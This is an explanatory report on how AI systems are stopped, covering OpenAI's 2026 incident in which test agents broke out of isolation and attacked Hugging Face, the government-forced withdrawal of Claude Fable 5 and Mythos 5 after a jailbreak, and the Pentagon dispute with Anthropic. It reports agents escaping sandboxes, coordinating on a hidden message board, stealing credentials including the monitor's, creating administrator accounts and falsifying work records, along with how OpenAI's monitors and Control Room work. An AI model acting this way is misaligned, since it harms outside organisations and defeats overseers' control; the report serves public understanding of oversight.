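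Without a fallback, operators have good reason to hesitate. If a stop costs *C* and would prevent a loss *H* that has probability *p*, it is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose the invented company with the payment agent could lose $500,000. While it still has its accounts clerks, a day's stop costs $5,000, so the finance director should order one once she thinks the loss is more than 1% likely. After the clerks have left, the same stop costs $100,000, so she should wait until the loss is more than 20% likely. Gathering the extra evidence takes time, which lengthens the decision stage even when everyone acts sensibly.

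Waymo has not said why it kept carrying passengers until 5:55, so whether such a calculation delayed it is conjecture. Even organisations that depend heavily on their systems can act fast if the harm is obvious. When criminals began encrypting the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, managers switched off all of its IT systems the same morning. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and the recovery took about four months.

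## The Hugging Face incident, 2026: stopping a laboratory's own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. Without being told to, agents under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had much less to lose from a shutdown than a hospital that would have to cancel appointments or a taxi company whose stopped cars may block the road, because no customer depended on the test. It also owned the models, the servers and the test environment. Its security staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the company took 32 days from that alert to shut down the last running version of the model family responsible.

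OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report on 26 August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The review concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of the stopping decisions comes from OpenAI and advisers it hired.

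### An alert that stopped nothing

In the test, ExploitGym, agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let them all install software from a shared internal server. From May, some agents in training used this server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

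On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The diagnosis was correct and came about a day after agents first gained administrator rights on the server. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

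OpenAI's report does not give the staff's reasons. They may have found an alert about hacking less alarming because it came from a hacking test, where the agents were doing roughly what the testers had asked. But stopping the agents would only have wasted some computing and delayed one test, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. The staff may have underestimated the possible harm because they had never seen their own agents attack another company.

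### Why the first stop did not hold

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account that agents had created and other signs that agents controlled the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They put a rebuilt server into service at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

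The responders had fixed a real fault by withdrawing a password that all the agents shared and closing the route agents had used to become administrators. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But the server kept the agents off the internet for less than 47 hours, and for at most a day after the tests resumed.

The repair did not change the model. OpenAI had trained it to keep working on hard problems for a very long time, and part of that training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned a reward, which made the model more likely to try again.

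The repair also did not change the task. ExploitGym's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot solve its problem and does not give up will probably look for a way around it, and if responders close one route, it may find another.

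The leaders who dealt with the outage treated it as a server security problem, and rebuilding the server wiped the message board only as a side effect. The teams who had seen the board in May and June had information that could have led OpenAI to ask why agents it had meant to isolate were working together. That question is about the model, and answering it would probably have taken more than two days. OpenAI had paused the tests but resumed them too early.

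### The break-in

Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, a little over 76 hours after they had regained internet access. They later took under 13 hours to go from controlling a single program there to having administrator access to several groups of machines. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many discovered the message board after OpenAI launched further batches of the test on 10 and 11 July. Stopping only the agents already running would therefore have left newly launched ones to continue the attack.

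OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. It already had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI did not end the attack either. Activity fell after many agents' runs terminated early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Both accounts may be right, because Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems even though it had no control over the model.

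Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. The two companies realised only on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. They found out after OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while dealing with the attack.

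### Ten days to stop everything

The alert that led to a full shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. It concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own network. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took over the machine running the shared server and created a new administrator account. Some of the stolen credentials belonged to the security monitoring tool.

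The events of that day also show why ending an agent's processes isn't enough. Some of the agents active on 19 July were running a different model from the one behind most of the attack. They found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, which they used to make themselves administrators. What agents left on the server stayed there after their run ended, and any later agent with access could pick it up.

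OpenAI therefore had a long clean-up to do. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The account from the previous afternoon lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after the first runs had stopped. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere, cut the research environment's outside connections and later removed the shared server from it. It also began rebuilding the affected machines, database and storage from scratch, and removed files that agents had placed in an outside account.

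Shutting down the model itself took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving its family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference of the model and others derived from it. OpenAI does not explain how this fits with the earlier report. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which was handling little traffic, so the 23 July report had missed at least one running version. OpenAI kept the checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

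| Period | Length | What happened | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Staff understood the alert but let the run continue | Decision |
| 5 to 8 July | 2 days | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed tests | Keeping the system stopped |
| 8 to 19 July | 11½ days | Agents went online and broke into Hugging Face | Detection |
| 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | Responders investigated while agents gained more access | Decision |
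| 19 to 29 July | 10 days | OpenAI searched for remaining copies and access | Execution and verification |

OpenAI took 32 days from the first alert to stop its agents, or about two months from the late-May observation. Knight took about two and a quarter hours from its first warning email, and Waymo about six hours from the first blocked fire engine. But OpenAI also had far more time to prevent the harm, because the break-in came two weeks after the first alert. Even a slow procedure would have been fast enough if it had led to a lasting stop.

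OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. Its published models kept running throughout, and the main effect of the stop was to delay research.

OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to prevent their own shutdown, which is what experiments on shutdown resistance test for. The agents did try to falsify records of their work. OpenAI found little evidence that they meant to deceive people rather than the program that marked the test. Wijk and colleagues judged that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained successful falsifications, all small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors read.

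### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that early signals should have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The monitoring system now pages safety, security and research staff at any hour after the most serious alerts. The main change is that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI adopted this rule voluntarily, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would make a means of rapid shutdown compulsory.

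OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains where the alerts come from. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and everything it has done with its tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

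The system has several stages because pausing work by default is only practical if false alarms are rare. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI runs 10,000 jobs a day and one is dangerous. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless jobs would produce about 100 false alarms a day. If a second check clears 99% of those, staff get about one a day, which they can handle. But if each check catches 90% of dangerous jobs and their errors are independent, the two together catch only 81%. Any system with several filters faces the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

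In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop research jobs. Its staff previously had no single tool for halting them across the company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once somebody has ended the job, Control Room refuses every further request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests.

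OpenAI put the stop at the point where the model produces output because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. A job with faulty code may ignore an order to stop, but it can't get more output from the model. The central register should also help with the problem of 29 July, since OpenAI can compare the models it has authorised with those that are running. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company constantly checks for models running outside the system.

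If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. The Insider reported that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. A similar precaution caused much of the trouble in the San Francisco blackout and the Facebook outage, but research jobs can usually wait without putting anyone in danger. OpenAI's public services, which customers depend on, have separate shutdown systems.

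OpenAI could stop a job about an hour after its monitors picked up a problem, allowing 30 minutes for detection, 30 minutes for a decision and 35 seconds for execution. This does not include verification or clean-up. Control Room stops a model from planning further steps, but it does not remove accounts, keys or programs that agents have already created, so the 22 administrator accounts would have remained.

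OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, and is working on ending tests automatically when staff do not answer a page. According to Raj, a monitoring system can already send Control Room an order to end a job. An automatic stop would save the half hour that staff now have to investigate, but it would depend entirely on the monitor's accuracy. Stopping a research job by mistake usually wastes only time, so research is a sensible place to try automatic stops first.

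### Whether the new rules would have worked

The current rule would have helped most on 19 July. If the alert had paged staff under that rule, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33 unless they could show that the alert was false. The agents read the stored passwords and keys more than two hours later, at 14:43.

It is less clear what would have happened on 27 June. The activity was real, so on a strict reading of the rule staff could not have called the alert false. But they already knew what the agents were doing and thought it acceptable, and people who expect hacking in a hacking test might still dismiss such an alert within the half hour. The rule also covers only the most serious alerts, and this one might not have qualified. OpenAI is defining the behaviour that staff must report to others. The definitions include attempts by agents in separate tests to coordinate, which would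 have covered the message board.

Staff also have to decide how much to pause. The rule refers to the "relevant activity", which on 27 June could have meant a single run. If staff had paused only that run, agents in other runs, which shared the same server and message board, could have carried on.

After replaying the recorded activity, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. Thirty hours before the first theft of data was 22:38 on 9 July. By then agents had been reaching outside websites for nearly two days, so unless the alert would have come much earlier than 22:38,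 OpenAI is probably measuring the 30 minutes from a later escape on the night of 9 July.

The replay is also a favourable test, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. It supports OpenAI's confidence in detection, but an alert does not stop anything by itself. OpenAI had already received one 14 days before the breach, which shows that the outcome depends at least as much on how staff respond.

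On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and, according to The Insider, contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. In July, the agents had been online for eleven and a half days before the alert that led to a stop. OpenAI says it contained the September incident. The isolation had failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it, but this time people knew about it while the training run was still going.

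Other incidents from the summer came to light much more slowly. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

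### Pausing the training of new models

OpenAI also paused much of its other work after each incident, including work on models that had not taken part. In July it stopped using its most advanced models for research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided individually which jobs could resume. In the following weeks it imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI described the cost and delays as great but gave no figure.

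OpenAI had promised to end its September pause in training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, Condon reported. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October, so the pause began on about 20 September, the day of the escape. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

For the restart on 7 July, OpenAI repaired the faults that the agents had already used. For this one, in September it set teams of its own agents to break out of the research environment and look for unknown faults. Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had found. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

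These measures mainly make it harder for a model to escape. A pause does not by itself change what a model has learned to do, which was the other reason the July repair failed. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to report impossible tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents they should not be working with. Anthropic's rollback of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 dealt with learned behaviour more directly.

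OpenAI also wants to make it harder to start or continue a risky run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. Every research job that uses agents now needs an approved safety case before Control Room lets it run. If OpenAI had required this on 7 July, someone would have had to explain why agents that had taken over one server would not take over its replacement.

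OpenAI set the conditions for resuming, judged whether it had met them and chose when to tell the public. Outside checks have been limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

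## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026: a shutdown ordered by government

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale, a month before OpenAI shut down its own research models and decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access to either model, and that evening Anthropic cut off access for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

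The two products share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that would use it to defend their systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help an attacker. A jailbreak is a way of getting round such safeguards.

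### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within about two days of the launch and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

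The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details. By that account, the deadline was 2:30 p.m., and the models stayed online after it passed.

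The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times.

Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also needed the cloud companies that resell its models to cut off access. Amazon's cloud business announced at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

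Anthropic therefore complied a little over four and a half hours after the letter and about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. The whole sequence took roughly a day from Jassy's warning to the government. Anthropic's published accounts do not describe any check that all routes to the models had closed, so these times may leave out part of the verification stage.

OpenAI needed ten days in July to find the remaining copies of its model family and the access its agents had gained. Anthropic probably had an easier task because customers reach a commercial model through a limited number of services, which the developer already tracks for billing. It had to close those services but not delete any weights. Anthropic probably kept running the model for tests, since it measured how well a new safeguard worked before restoring customers' access. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on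 sale.

Anthropic's cooperation made this speed possible. The company thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening, although by its own source's account it missed the 90-minute deadline officials had given it by telephone. A developer that also ignored the letter, or went to court before acting, could have kept its models online for much longer. The government would then have had to go to the cloud companies or the data centres. The shutdown also provides no evidence of how a model might resist, because Anthropic only had to refuse its customers' requests.

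### An export licence as an off switch

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, but did not order it to switch anything off. US export law covers technical information as well as goods, and under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

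Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers this legal basis plausible but uncertain. Model weights fit the definition of controlled technology fairly well, but customers who use a hosted model never receive the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and the department lifted the controls 18 days later, so the legal question remains open.

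### Why everyone lost access

The order did not apply to American citizens in the United States, but they lost access to the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online account may reveal an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a British engineer working in Boston. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

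Many people also use a model without having an account with its developer. A bank may build Fable 5 into a tool for its staff through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic then knows which bank is using the model but not which employee is typing the question. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company can breach the controls if its foreign staff access a restricted model indirectly, including through automated agents.

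A check that correctly identified 99% of foreign nationals would not have solved the problem. If 100 million people used a model and half of them were foreign nationals, the check would still let 500,000 of them through. (These numbers are invented, though Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.) With penalties threatened and no time to build even this check, cutting off everyone was the only safe way to comply.

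An operator can therefore switch off a model for particular users only to the extent that it knows who they are. Anthropic knew much more about who used Mythos, because it had approved each organisation. Some weeks before the June order, officials had asked it to end one telecommunications company's access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic says it did so quickly, and no other customer had to lose access. Mythos 5 also returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could allow named organisations to use Mythos 5, but it had no such list of users for Fable 5.

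Developers could make future shutdowns more selective by collecting more information about their users, such as proof of citizenship. Users would lose some privacy, and business customers would have to pass on details about their staff. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that global firms might end up giving staff access to tools based on citizenship instead of role.

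However, the government may not have wanted a selective switch. If the Anthropic source is right about the 1 p.m. call, officials had already demanded the removal of both models for everyone. The export letter had that effect, although it did not explicitly require it.

### The disputed reason

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

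According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that it tried on the exploit could reproduce it.

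These tests were Anthropic's own, and Anthropic wanted Fable back on the market. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government's response was disproportionate, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

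Sacks described the jailbreak as far more serious. In Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

The White House may have had another reason for the controls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not mention this in conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

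A ban on foreign nationals fits a concern about Chinese access better than one about a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well. But if officials were worried about one suspect organisation, they could have asked Anthropic to cut it off, as they had before. They may have had both concerns and used export law because it was the quickest tool.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. His explanation is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards, unless officials worried mainly about Mythos, which has fewer of them. Outsiders would need to see the evaluation to judge his explanation.

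### The case for acting first

The government had good reasons to act before it could explain itself. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason not to raise a false alarm. At least five other companies had also contacted senior officials. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

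If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it against banks or power grids before anyone completed a technical review. Unlike the theft of a bank's data, a mistaken shutdown can be reversed. A full public explanation might also have helped other people repeat the jailbreak, or revealed intelligence about China. A shutdown usually disrupts least in the first days after a launch, when few customers depend on the product.

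This argument is weaker if attackers could get the same help from another model, such as GPT-5.5, because shutting down Fable 5 would then prevent very little harm, however dangerous the technique was. The government therefore needed to know both whether the jailbreak worked and how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. Officials might not have been able to find this out on Friday afternoon, but running Amazon's prompts on a few other models should not have taken weeks.

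The need for speed also doesn't explain why officials gave Anthropic so little detail. They could have told the company exactly what to fix and still kept the jailbreak from the public.

Members of Congress mostly criticised the procedure. In a letter on 18 June, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what would lead the department to restore access. They requested a reply by 26 June. In an August letter to the administration, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but objected to decisions made by "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" standards. They asked how a company could present evidence and appeal, and what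 standards governed emergency action.

Kessler responded to some of this by saying that the law did not require him to consult other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Such letters can therefore be issued quickly, but fewer people can catch a mistake. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, provided Congress defines a fair and transparent process for using it. Several bills would create shutdown powers in law.

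### What the shutdown cost

Requests failed for customers who had built Fable 5 into their software. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify, a web hosting company that passes requests on to AI models, reported such failures on 13 June. The obvious replacement was Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model, which Amazon told its cloud customers they could keep using. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their contracts and data rules before switching. There are no good figures on how many customers moved to Opus 4.8, how many chose a competitor and how many waited.

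The senators mention that the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. Investors may have expected the laboratory to gain customers, but the rise is weak evidence that customers switched to it.

Allied governments and foreign companies had more to lose because they had wanted Mythos to help secure their systems. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organisations for the earlier version, many of them overseas, and later added about 50 more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models set back allies' cyber capabilities. The loss also undermined an American programme to sell AI abroad. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the government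 had shown it was willing to cut off all foreign use of America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly".

Moussouris said that the researchers had asked Fable 5 the kind of question that people who defend computer systems normally ask, and that AI models need to answer such questions if defence is to keep up with attack. A shutdown takes the model away from both attackers and defenders, but attackers can turn to other models, while a hospital or bank that was using Mythos to find its own weaknesses has to find them more slowly. Nobody has estimated how many repairs the suspension delayed.

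Even so, Fable 5 was fairly easy to do without. It had been on sale for three days, its predecessor was still running, and no hospital or power grid is known to have depended on it. A similar order two years after launch, covering every model from one developer, would be much more disruptive.

### The return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many security experts think this is impossible for any current model, so if the government had insisted on it, Fable 5 would have had to stay offline indefinitely.

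On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after being offline for more than five times as long as it had been on sale. The overseas members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

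Anthropic's main change to the product was a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of weaker performance.

This repair deals with one known technique, much as OpenAI's July repair closed the routes its agents had already used. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, so it also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale of severity. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the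 first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models, technical staff to help test them, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company agreed to report malicious activity. These promises may help officials decide faster and on better evidence next time, but they do not limit when officials may issue another letter.

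Other developers have since had reason to consult the government before launching a model. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

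## Claude in the US military and Grok: switching off politically charged systems

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, partly because officials feared that the company might switch off its model Claude during a war. Anthropic was already suing the government over this attempt to stop people using its models when, in June, officials wanted it to take two models offline within hours. It obeyed that export-control order while the lawsuit continued.

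In this section, a system is politically charged if many people see switching it off, or leaving it on, as taking sides. This depends less on what the system does than on who uses it, who owns it and who gives the order. The payment agent from the earlier example is politically neutral in a company's accounts office, but it would be politically charged if it paid a party's campaign staff the week before an election. People may have the technical means to stop such a system and still disagree bitterly about who should be allowed to use them. This happened with Claude in the US military and with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X.

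### The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's switch

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other uses. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dropped most of the other restrictions but kept these two. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and believed that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

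On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it. On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

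Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the department's risk assessment on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration two weeks later, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so.

Anthropic answered that it had no technical means of doing this. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that the company only hands the model over to the department or a main contractor. Once installed, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users type. A monitor in the government version records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic would have to supply a new one, which the cloud providers and the department would test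 before use.

This is Anthropic's own evidence, but the government did not rebut it and soon dropped its claim. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael wrote only about the danger of updates. The government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of the model. That worry is harder to dismiss, because tests on sample prompts can miss a change designed to appear only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every supplier of AI models, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals in this respect, which left only the argument that it did not trust Anthropic.

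A developer's power to stop its model depends largely on where the model runs. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because it and its cloud partners controlled access to the model, but it could not have withdrawn a copy on a military network.

### Why the public and a commander want different switches

If an AI system helps to choose targets, the public may find it reassuring that somebody outside the army could stop it. A commander may see that as a weakness, because somebody who cannot see the battle could disable the system by mistake, under pressure or on principle. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that armed forces cannot plan around the uncertainty created by a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. He also filed a brief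 supporting the government.

The fear has some basis in experience. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. By his account, an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to it. Even so, a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on calling a supplier for permission.

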